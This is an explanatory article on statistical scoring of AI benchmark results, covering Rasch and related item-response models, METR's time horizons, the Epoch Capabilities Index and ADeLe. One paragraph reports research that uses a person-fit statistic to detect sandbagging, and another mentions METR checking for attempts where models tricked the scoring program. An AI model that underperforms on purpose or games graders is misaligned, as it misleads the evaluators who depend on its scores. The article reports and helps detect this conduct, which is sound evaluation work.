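Ability appears only in the first part, which depends on the results only through their total. Once the evaluator knows the total, knowing which tasks the AI model solved adds no information about its ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

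The second part does depend on the pattern, and it makes A's record about 260,000 times as probable as B's, whatever ability the two models share. The Rasch model therefore gives A and B the same score, even though it implies that a record like B's should almost never occur.

The total is enough to compare models only if they attempted the same tasks the same number of times. Suppose a third model tries only tasks 5 to 8 and succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts. Its success rate is 40%, below A's 52.5%, but its fitted ability is 6.0 because all its tasks were hard. This adjustment for task difficulty makes the Rasch model useful in practice when AI models have taken different tests.

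An AI model that succeeds in every attempt has no finite ability estimate, because the expected total approaches the maximum as ability rises but never reaches it. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect record on Cybench would have this problem. Evaluators usually solve it by adding a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the results about which abilities are plausible. The score of a model with a perfect record then depends partly on the prior.

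### Whether the pattern should count

In the Rasch model, a success on task 8 raises the ability estimate no more than a success on task 1. For a fixed total number of successes, each unexpected success on a hard task comes with an additional failure on an easier one, and their effects on the estimate cancel exactly.

One advantage is that a lucky success has a limited effect on the ability score. An extra success on any task would raise A's or B's estimated ability by about 0.2, whereas B's single success on task 8 raised its at-least-once score from 6 to 8. The ability score is also easy to check by counting successes.

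The first objection is that the Rasch model appears to be wrong about B. It predicts that B, with an ability of 4.7, will succeed on task 2 in 94% of attempts. If that were right, the chance of one success or fewer in five attempts would be about 1 in 14,000. A company that relied on the prediction would be badly misled about that task.

Evaluators can keep the total as the score and report the misfit separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a person-fit statistic, which compares the probability of a record with the value expected at that ability under the statistical model. A value of zero is typical, and a large negative value means too many failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. For the invented models, the statistic is about +1.8 for A, whose results are somewhat more orderly than the Rasch model predicts, and about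 −3.5 for B, whose results are far less orderly than predicted.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently when it is being evaluated. They instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some harmful requests. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It can't distinguish deliberate behaviour from a real gap in skills, so a flagged record still needs investigation.

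Psychometricians disagree about what to do when results don't fit Rasch's equation. His followers treat the equation as a requirement for good measurement, and would revise or remove the tasks that break it. Others treat it as a description of the data, and would choose a more flexible equation. An AI evaluator who removed task 2 to improve the fit would also remove the evidence of B's weakness.

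### A slope for each task

The Rasch model assumes that success rates rise equally sharply with ability on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a slope, *a*ᵢ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ))).

The steeper a task's slope, the more cleanly it separates weaker models from stronger ones, which do about equally well when the slope is near zero.

The equation for ability becomes

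Σ*a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ = *n* × Σ*a*ᵢPᵢ.

Each success now counts in proportion to its task's slope, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) also shows. Difficulty still doesn't affect the weight, so a success on a hard task counts more than one on an easy task only if the hard task has the steeper slope.

Models A and B can now get different scores. If task 2 has a slope of 0.5, task 6 has a slope of 2, and the rest keep a slope of 1, A scores 4.8 and B scores 5.6. B scores higher because its failures are on task 2, which has little weight, and its surprising successes are on task 6, which has a lot. If those two slopes are swapped, A scores 4.7 and B scores 3.4.

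Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight benchmarks of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and found that slopes varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. But these differences can have little effect on rankings. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), abilities estimated with a two-parameter model ranked AI models almost exactly as their average scores did, with rank correlations from 0.97 to 1.00.

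The weights also depend on which AI models supplied the results. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, mostly using the probability each model gave to the correct option. On high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions got a slope of zero, so doing well on them added nothing to a model's score. This doesn't make them bad questions, because models that can't work through a problem before answering may all be close to guessing. A group of stronger models could produce quite different slopes.

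A task's slope can be negative. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) fitted a two-parameter model to the results of about 40 game-playing systems on Atari games, counting a score at or above human level as a success. Four of the 41 games they could analyse had negative slopes. One was Tennis, where a system can avoid losing points by never serving. A success on such a task lowers the system's fitted ability, which makes little sense for a capability score.

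### Guessing and careless errors

In both statistical models so far, the chance of success falls towards zero for very weak AI models and rises towards 100% for very strong ones. Neither limit fits every test. An AI model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time, and a very strong one may still make a careless error or be marked wrong by a faulty grader.

The three-parameter model adds a lower limit, *g*, for guessing. The four-parameter model also adds an upper limit, *u*, so that

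P = *g* + (*u* − *g*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the upper limit a question's feasibility, meaning the highest success rate an excellent model can reach on it.

Both limits reduce the weight of surprising results. At an ability of 4.7, the Rasch model gives a 3.6% chance of success on task 8. A guessing rate of 5% raises that chance to 8.4%. Only 42% of the expected successes then come from ability, so a success on that task counts 42% as much as it would without guessing. An upper limit does the same for failures on easy tasks. If careless errors spoil 5% of otherwise successful attempts, only 57% of the expected failures on task 2 come from a lack of ability, so each failure counts 57% as much.

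Here are the abilities of A and B with all slopes equal to 1:

| Assumption | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No guessing or careless errors | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5% guessing | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 5% careless errors | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Both | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A comes out ahead if the scoring allows for guesses, and B does if it allows for careless errors. All the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but their direction depends on which unexpected results the evaluator chooses to discount.

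The correction gives B's failures less weight, but they remain very unlikely under the model. Even with 5% careless errors and an ability of 5.3, B would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding at most once on task 2. The chance is so low because the model treats careless errors as independent, and B failed the same task four times.

Guessing rates make most sense for multiple-choice questions. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider them inappropriate for tasks such as video games, where random play should score poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether adding guessing rates and upper limits improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. By one standard criterion, guessing rates were worthwhile on one of their eight benchmarks and upper limits on none, and by a stricter criterion neither was worthwhile on any.

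### A slope for each AI model

Instead of giving each task a slope, an evaluator can fix the difficulties in advance and give each AI model its own slope, *s*. If *m* is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*m* − *b*ᵢ))).

This is an ordinary logistic regression of success on difficulty, and METR's time horizon uses such a curve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces the idea to psychologists' work in 1975 and 1983 on curves that show how one person's success rate changes with item difficulty.

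| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty with 50% success | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Slope | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| Difficulty with 80% success | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Difficulty with 10% success | 5.5 | 9.7 |

The 50% points are nearly equal, like the Rasch scores, but B's disordered results give it a much lower slope. A's fitted curve falls from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure within about three levels. B's curve is so gentle that it reaches 80% only at very easy tasks and would still be at 10% beyond the hardest task in the test. The 10% figure is an extrapolation with almost no evidence behind it. The slopes are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 1.0 for A and 0.17 for B.

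A low slope doesn't prove that the results are out of order. The fit uses only two numbers from each record, the number of successes and the sum of their difficulties. For B these are 21 and 74. A model with 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 successes on tasks of rising difficulty would have the same two numbers, so it would get the same slope and the same 80% point, even though its success rate never rises as tasks get harder. Since a steady decline and a sharp gap on task 2 can produce the same slope, the evaluator still has to look at individual tasks.

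Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo connect this slope to how general a system is. They compare a pocket calculator that fails only when numbers get too large with one that can multiply only even numbers. The first calculator's curve falls steeply at some level of difficulty, while the second's is flatter because it fails on odd numbers even when the problem is easy. But a model's curve would also be flat if the difficulty ranking suited other models better.

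### Tasks with ordered milestones

Long tasks often have stages. A hacking task might require an AI model to find a flaw, exploit it, and then copy a protected file. Recording only the final result discards information about AI models that get part of the way. Scoring the stages as three separate tasks is also wrong, because the statistical models above assume that results are independent once ability is known, and an AI model can't reach the third stage without completing the first two.

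A graded-response model gives each milestone its own threshold and uses the logistic curve to calculate the chance of getting at least that far. With thresholds of 2, 4 and 6, an AI model with an ability of 4.7 has a 94% chance of reaching the first milestone, a 67% chance of reaching the second and a 21% chance of reaching the third. Its chance of stopping at the second is the difference between the last two chances, which is about 45% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The thresholds are always in order, because an AI model can't be more likely to reach the third milestone than the second.

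The partial-credit model applies the Rasch equation to one step at a time. For example, among attempts that end at either the first or the second milestone, it treats the second as a success and the first as a failure. The total number of milestones reached then determines ability, as the number of successes does in the Rasch model. The thresholds can come out in the wrong order, often because few attempts stop at a particular milestone. If nearly every AI model that finds the flaw also exploits it, finding the flaw is barely a separate level.

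*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) applies the graded approach to people instead of AI models. It compares novices who used a language model for laboratory tasks with novices who used only the internet. For each task, the researchers recorded the furthest step each participant completed and estimated how much access to the language model changed the odds of getting further. A participant who completed four of five steps therefore still contributed to the estimate.

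### Correlated attempts

The formulas for A and B treat their 40 attempts as independent once ability and difficulty are known. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5's attempts did so on about two-thirds of METR's roughly two-hour tasks.

One way to handle repeated attempts is to reduce each set to its majority result. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this in its main analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This avoids treating repeated attempts as independent evidence, but it discards how often the attempts succeeded. The paper also tries counting every attempt, which requires the attempts in each set to be independent and equally likely to succeed.

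A beta-binomial model keeps all the attempts and allows for the correlation. It treats the Rasch prediction as an average and lets the AI model's true chance vary around it from task to task, following a beta distribution. If α and β are the distribution's two parameters, the correlation between attempts at the same task is

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1),

as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. For estimating a success rate, *n* correlated attempts are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an average chance of 50% and a correlation of 0.5, a model fails all five attempts at a task 25% of the time, compared with 3% if the attempts were independent. GPT-5's pattern over METR's usual six runs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.7, which would make six runs worth little more than one.

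The correction can also change the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, Model A's ability is 4.6 and Model B's is 5.1, with standard errors of about 0.7 instead of 0.46. Estimated ability no longer depends only on the total number of successes, because the first success on a task is stronger evidence of ability than the fourth. B benefits from succeeding at least once on seven tasks, although the gap between the models is still smaller than the uncertainty.

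Results on several benchmarks suggest that repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, extended a Rasch model to allow for this and found a much better fit on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents. Using software introduced in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute found that a beta-binomial model also fitted better on GAIA, another agent benchmark, where AI models tended to solve a task either always or never.

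Ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied a related problem, in which a language model judges the same answer several times. On one benchmark, treating the judgements as independent made the uncertainty ranges about 12 times narrower than the beta-binomial ones. This assumption also led to underestimates of the total error rate in all 42 settings tested. For AI agents, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* warns that methods which ignore this kind of structure can show differences between models that aren't real.

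### Estimating difficulty from few AI models

The invented tasks had known difficulties, but in practice evaluators usually have to estimate difficulty from the same results they use to estimate ability. The obvious way to do this can give wrong estimates.

Suppose many AI models each try two tasks once. Sixty pass only the easier task and 20 pass only the harder one. In the Rasch model, when an AI model passes exactly one of the two, the odds that it passed the easier one are exp(*b*₂ − *b*₁), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the difficulties of the easier and harder tasks. The odds here are 60 to 20, so the difficulties are ln 3, or about 1.1 units, apart. The AI model's ability cancels out of the odds, so tasks can be compared without knowing how able the test-takers are. Followers of Rasch value this property highly.

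Joint maximum likelihood estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. In this example, it places each model that passed one task halfway between the two difficulties, and the estimated gap becomes 2 × ln 3, or 2.2, which is twice the correct value. Testing more AI models doesn't reduce this error, because each one adds another unknown ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) rejects the method for this reason. The error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and evaluators can avoid it by averaging over plausible abilities instead of using a single estimate for each model.

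Having few AI models is a separate problem that a better method can't fully solve. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in estimated task difficulties and slopes falls with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same model again reduces noise in its results but doesn't increase the number of distinct models.

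Slope estimates are less reliable than difficulty estimates. A task that happens to separate the tested models perfectly has no finite slope estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups and picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first group. On AdvBench, a test of refusals, the slopes of those questions in the second group were only 28% as steep as in the first. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

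In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions, using at most 12 pass-or-fail results per question, one from each language model. A neural network helped by sharing information across questions, and it predicted 80% of held-out results correctly. But a network that started from the one-parameter model predicted almost as well, so the accuracy is weak evidence that each question's estimated guessing rate and upper limit are right.

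Difficulty estimates can look stable even when they come from few models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the fit with each model removed in turn. For every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. This is a weak test because each new fit keeps 11 of the 12 models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used a stricter test, comparing difficulties from two separate groups of 500 models, and found a correlation of 0.99. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so the two groups contained many closely related models.

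Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted one Rasch model to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, where an agent is a language model plus the software through which it acts. Most agents had tried only some of the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer warn that a bad estimate of an agent's ability can distort the estimated difficulties of the tasks it tried, so they used priors to limit this distortion.

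A task's fitted difficulty also reflects anything else that makes agents fail. One programming task in the data had a success rate of 9% and ranked among the hardest tenth of its benchmark, but OpenAI had flagged it in an audit because its instructions left out necessary information. The Rasch model assigns a high difficulty to demanding and unfair tasks alike, so an evaluator should inspect the hardest tasks before treating them as the top of the scale.

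### A Rasch fit on CWE-bench

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 tasks created by planting security flaws in real software. Agents have to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they are. Eleven agents attempted every task four times, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the number of successes.

The fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their average success rates, which follows from the proof above, since every agent attempted every task four times. The fit is useful for placing agents and tasks on the same scale. The agents fall into three tiers:

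| Tier | Agents | Predicted success on the task of median difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% |
| Lower | The other five | 42% |

The top tier's ability is about 1.5 units above the lower tier's, which multiplies the odds of success by 4.6 on every task. In the fitted model, 66 tasks have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, so the agent should fail each of them more often than not. Resampling gives a range of 48 to 78 for this count. The count can't be calculated from an average success rate of 67% alone, because the same average could come from many tasks with moderate chances of success or from a mixture of easy and impossible ones.

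Twenty of the tasks went unsolved, so the results show only that those tasks are very hard for these agents. An attempt counts as a failure if the AI company's safety filter blocks it, so a task can look difficult because it resembles an attack.

Ranking agents by ability hides some differences between them, just as ranking by average success does. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the leading agents, have similar abilities, so the Rasch model predicts a similar number of tasks on which each agent succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. But Claude had such mixed results on 66 tasks and Astra on only 44. Astra tends to solve a task every time or never, which is the pattern a beta-binomial model is meant to capture. Claude also solved 33 tasks at least once that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Claude never did.

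### A different theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that average accuracy and Rasch ability scores mean different things, even if they rank AI models in the same order. Under average accuracy, capability is the expected success rate on a particular collection of tasks. In statistical models with ability and difficulty, such as the Rasch model, capability is a hidden quantity that produces success and failure, and the tasks are only a way to estimate it. Jo and Wilson call these different theories of capability, and they want evaluators to state which one they are using.

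If an evaluator adds ten trivial tasks to the invented test and Model A passes all five attempts at each, its average rises from 52.5% to 79%, but its Rasch ability stays at 4.7 because the new successes were almost certain. The higher average would mislead someone interested in A's underlying ability, but it is the better measure of how often A will succeed on this new mixture of work.

Jo and Wilson compared both theories on seven small open-source language models and found that the rankings mostly agreed. But one model with the same accuracy on two tests received a lower ability estimate on one because its questions were easier. Jo and Wilson also describe theories with several skills, in which a task may require all of its skills or only one. Such a theory could represent B's weakness on task 2 as a missing skill, but only if the evaluator already knew which skills each task required.

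A hidden ability is useful only if it predicts results, which requires strong assumptions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the fitted parameters depend on the group of models tested, and that they can't predict success on a task whose difficulty nobody has estimated. Jo and Wilson add that AI models make systematic errors. A change in wording can make a model fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly, and most benchmarks include only one wording of each question. Repeating the same wording doesn't average out these errors.

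Some developers would reject the whole debate because they see a benchmark as an engineering tool for finding out quickly whether a change has helped, and they consider average accuracy good enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept this use but say that even a simple average assumes something about which differences matter. The assumption does little harm when developers compare two versions of a model on the same tasks, since the Rasch model would rank them the same way. It matters much more when someone uses the score to predict performance on other tasks.

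## Statistical scores in use: METR, Epoch AI and ADeLe

METR, Epoch AI and ADeLe all score AI models with curves of the kind just described. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and Epoch infers difficulty from models' results. ADeLe, a system for rating what a question demands, gives each question 18 separate ratings instead of one for overall difficulty.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

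METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR has no usable human times for 29% of these tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

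METR then runs the AI model on every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also looks for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers correct the marks.

Some tasks are similar to each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. It weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

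The next step is to fit a curve. If *t* is the task's length, the predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

This is the curve with a separate slope for each AI model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR chooses the *h* and β that maximise

Σ *w* [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)],

where *w* is a task's weight and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Solving the curve for any other success rate *p* gives

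*p* horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. To get a margin of error, METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its results, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each sample. This gave the interval of 5 to 66 hours for this model.

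The strongest models have since reached the limits of the task set. When METR (2026) introduced the set in January 2026, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models. No task was longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's latest figures come from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Because the tasks changed, the increase from 12 hours to 27 reflects both real progress and the different test.

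### How failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its time horizons depend on the method of calculation. In one test, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. No result got worse, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

The logistic curve causes this because it predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. Maximum likelihood gives each result a penalty of −ln of the probability the curve assigned to it. A failure with a predicted probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.7, and one with a predicted probability of 0.1% has a penalty of 6.9. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore outweigh many ordinary results.

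Flattening the curve is the easiest way to fit those failures. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, but it also falls to 50% at a longer task length. Results on very long tasks would normally prevent this, but METR's set had almost none. When the short tasks are all successes, the curve can be much steeper, with a slope of about 0.95 instead of 0.6, so it reaches 80% at a longer task length and 50% at a shorter one.

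The effect is easy to reproduce with the eight invented tasks. Another invented model, Model C, makes five attempts at each and has 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2 successes on tasks 1 to 8. Its only failures are on the easiest task and the two hardest.

The fitted curve depends only on Model C's number of successes, 34, and the sum of their difficulties, 147. It has a slope of 0.235 and a 50% point, *m*, of 12.3, far beyond the hardest task. If the two failures on task 1 become passes, the totals rise to 36 and 149, and the 50% point drops to 7.8.

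| Failures on task 1 | Slope | 50% point | 80% point | Predicted success on task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.235 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 73% |
| One | 0.505 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 65% |
| None | 2.21 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 38% |

Model C succeeded in 40% of its attempts at task 8. The steep curve in the last row fits that result well, but under that curve the probability of two failures in five attempts at task 1 would be about one in a trillion. Under the flat curve the probability is 3.5%, but that curve badly overestimates Model C on the hardest task.

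This doesn't happen to every model. Let μ and *v* be the mean and variance of the task difficulties, with each task weighted by P(1 − P), which is largest where the result is most uncertain. A slight improvement on a task of difficulty *b* lowers the 50% point whenever

(*m* − μ)(μ − *b*) > *v*.

For Model C, μ is 5.3 and *v* is 4.7, so improving on any of tasks 1 to 4 would lower the score. If a model's 50% point lies near the middle of the tasks, *m* − μ is close to zero and doing better on easy tasks raises the score. This fits METR's results, in which the same alteration to short tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon of only one model, Opus 4.6, which was the closest to the end of the task set.

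A mistake in METR's own analysis had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Other curves and a shared slope

METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard curve. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a predicted failure rate of at least 1 in 200. METR based that figure loosely on research into human error rates on trivial tasks. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(*x*)/π, which approaches certainty much more slowly. For a task seven units easier than the 50% point, the logistic curve predicts failure 0.09% of the time and the Cauchy curve 4.5%, so a slip on an easy task has less effect.

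Some other versions minimise squared errors, which limits the effect of any single unexpected result. Others, such as a rolling average and isotonic regression, do not assume a fixed curve shape. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons.

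METR compared the methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the hidden results. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were the same, apparently because a slope estimated from one model's results is mostly noise.

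A shared slope also removes the odd behaviour in Model C's results. With the slope fixed at 1, Model C's 50% point is 7.6, and it rises to 8.3 if its failures on task 1 are changed to passes. With a fixed slope and human time as the difficulty, the curve is a Rasch model. The score depends only on the weighted number of successes, so an extra success can never lower it.

The drawback of a shared slope is that Models A and B would tie again. The 80% horizon would also be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model (about a fifth in METR's fit), so it couldn't show that one model is more dependable than another with the same 50% horizon.

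Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared-slope version but dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let difficulty rise at varying rates as human time increases, using one curve to convert human time to difficulty for all 26 AI models in the data. A second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and allows for correlation between attempts at the same task.

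That correlation was strong. If attempts were independent and the shared-slope curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

Both versions beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy that Nguyen and Fithian calculated for hidden task families. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, and a straight line can't represent that flat stretch. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

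A fitted curve can differ from the results it summarises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The curve therefore predicts a success rate below 50% for every task in that group.

Such a gap can arise because a logistic fit makes the weighted total of expected successes equal the actual total, so a better result than predicted at one length must be offset by worse-than-predicted results at other lengths. An evaluator who looked for the point where the raw success rate drops below 50% could have reported a horizon of more than an hour. But a group covering a narrow range of lengths contains few tasks, so one unusual family of tasks can change its raw success rate a lot. The 59-minute figure summarizes performance at all lengths and shouldn't be read as the model's success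 rate on one-hour tasks.

### Noise in task times and the choice of tasks

METR's formula treats each task's length as known exactly, but the human times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors of this size can bias the horizon. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. When METR reduced every length above eight hours to eight, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

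METR also added more noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. The results for Opus 4.6 are below, with the figures before correction worked back from the percentage changes that METR reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
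| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull (a survival curve) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The correction brings the four 50% horizons much closer together and hardly changes the shared-slope estimate, which also favours a shared slope. But METR warns against relying on the exact figures, because the method extends a trend into a region with no data. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

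Another correction has the opposite effect. METR's averages leave out people who failed a task, and those who succeed are probably faster than typical. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's horizons could therefore be too high or too low overall.

The same analysis found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons can be much less certain than the trend because some errors affect every horizon by the same factor. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that increases with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, since METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

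METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these analysis decisions. About 15% of its tasks are public. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

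Training on the published tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR concludes that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index can cover far more subjects than METR's horizon because it doesn't need human times. It treats each benchmark as if it were a single task. The predicted score of AI model *i* on benchmark *j* is

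score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model applied to a percentage instead of a pass or a fail. The fitting procedure looks for the values that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones.

The equation doesn't fix the zero point or unit of the capability scale. Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scores therefore have no natural unit, which Nguyen and Fithian see as a necessary drawback of combining many benchmarks.

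Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, and the fit uses the scores that exist. Suppose an older model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 30% on a hard benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 3, the older model's capability is 1.4 and the newer one's is 2.2. The index then predicts that the older model would score 17% on the hard benchmark and the newer one 90% on the easy benchmark.

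That comparison depends entirely on the three-unit gap, which has to be estimated from other models tested on both benchmarks. If the true gap were two units, the newer model's capability would be 1.2 and it would rank below the older one. The concern that the method overstates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks matters here, because models tested mainly on them would get too much credit. Published results are also not a random sample. If developers mostly report scores that make their models look good, the index will have the same bias.

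Treating a benchmark as one task removes any disorder within it. If the eight invented tasks formed a benchmark, Models A and B would each enter the calculation as 52.5%, and B's failures on task 2 would no longer be visible. Disorder between benchmarks remains in the data, but it appears only as prediction errors, not in the index.

Those errors are large enough to matter, as the Claude models' uneven results in programming and mathematics show. The index roughly predicts benchmark scores but can't identify which individual tasks a model will fail.

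### ADeLe's 18 demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, drops the single order of difficulty to handle results that don't follow it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the 2025 paper that introduced ADeLe, describes 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. They include searching through information, understanding text, reasoning with numbers, modelling other people's minds and knowing particular subjects. Others cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes.

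A language model rates every question from 0 to 5 on each demand, following written descriptions of the levels. The paper applied these ratings to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. For each demand, a tested model's success rate is plotted against the rated level, and its ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. This gives each tested model a profile of 18 abilities.

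This could help with a case like Model B. Suppose task 2 requires no special knowledge but involves finding one detail in a very long document. It may take people only a few minutes and still require strong search skills. If Model B is weak at searching and good at everything else, we would expect it to fail task 2 and succeed on task 6. One task can be called harder than another without qualification only if it is at least as demanding in all 18 respects, and many pairs of tasks won't meet that condition.

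If the explanation is right, Model B should also fail other tasks that demand a lot of searching, and this can be tested. The eight invented tasks alone can't support the explanation, because 18 abilities can be used to explain almost any pattern in eight results. ADeLe therefore needs thousands of questions, rated without looking at the model's answers.

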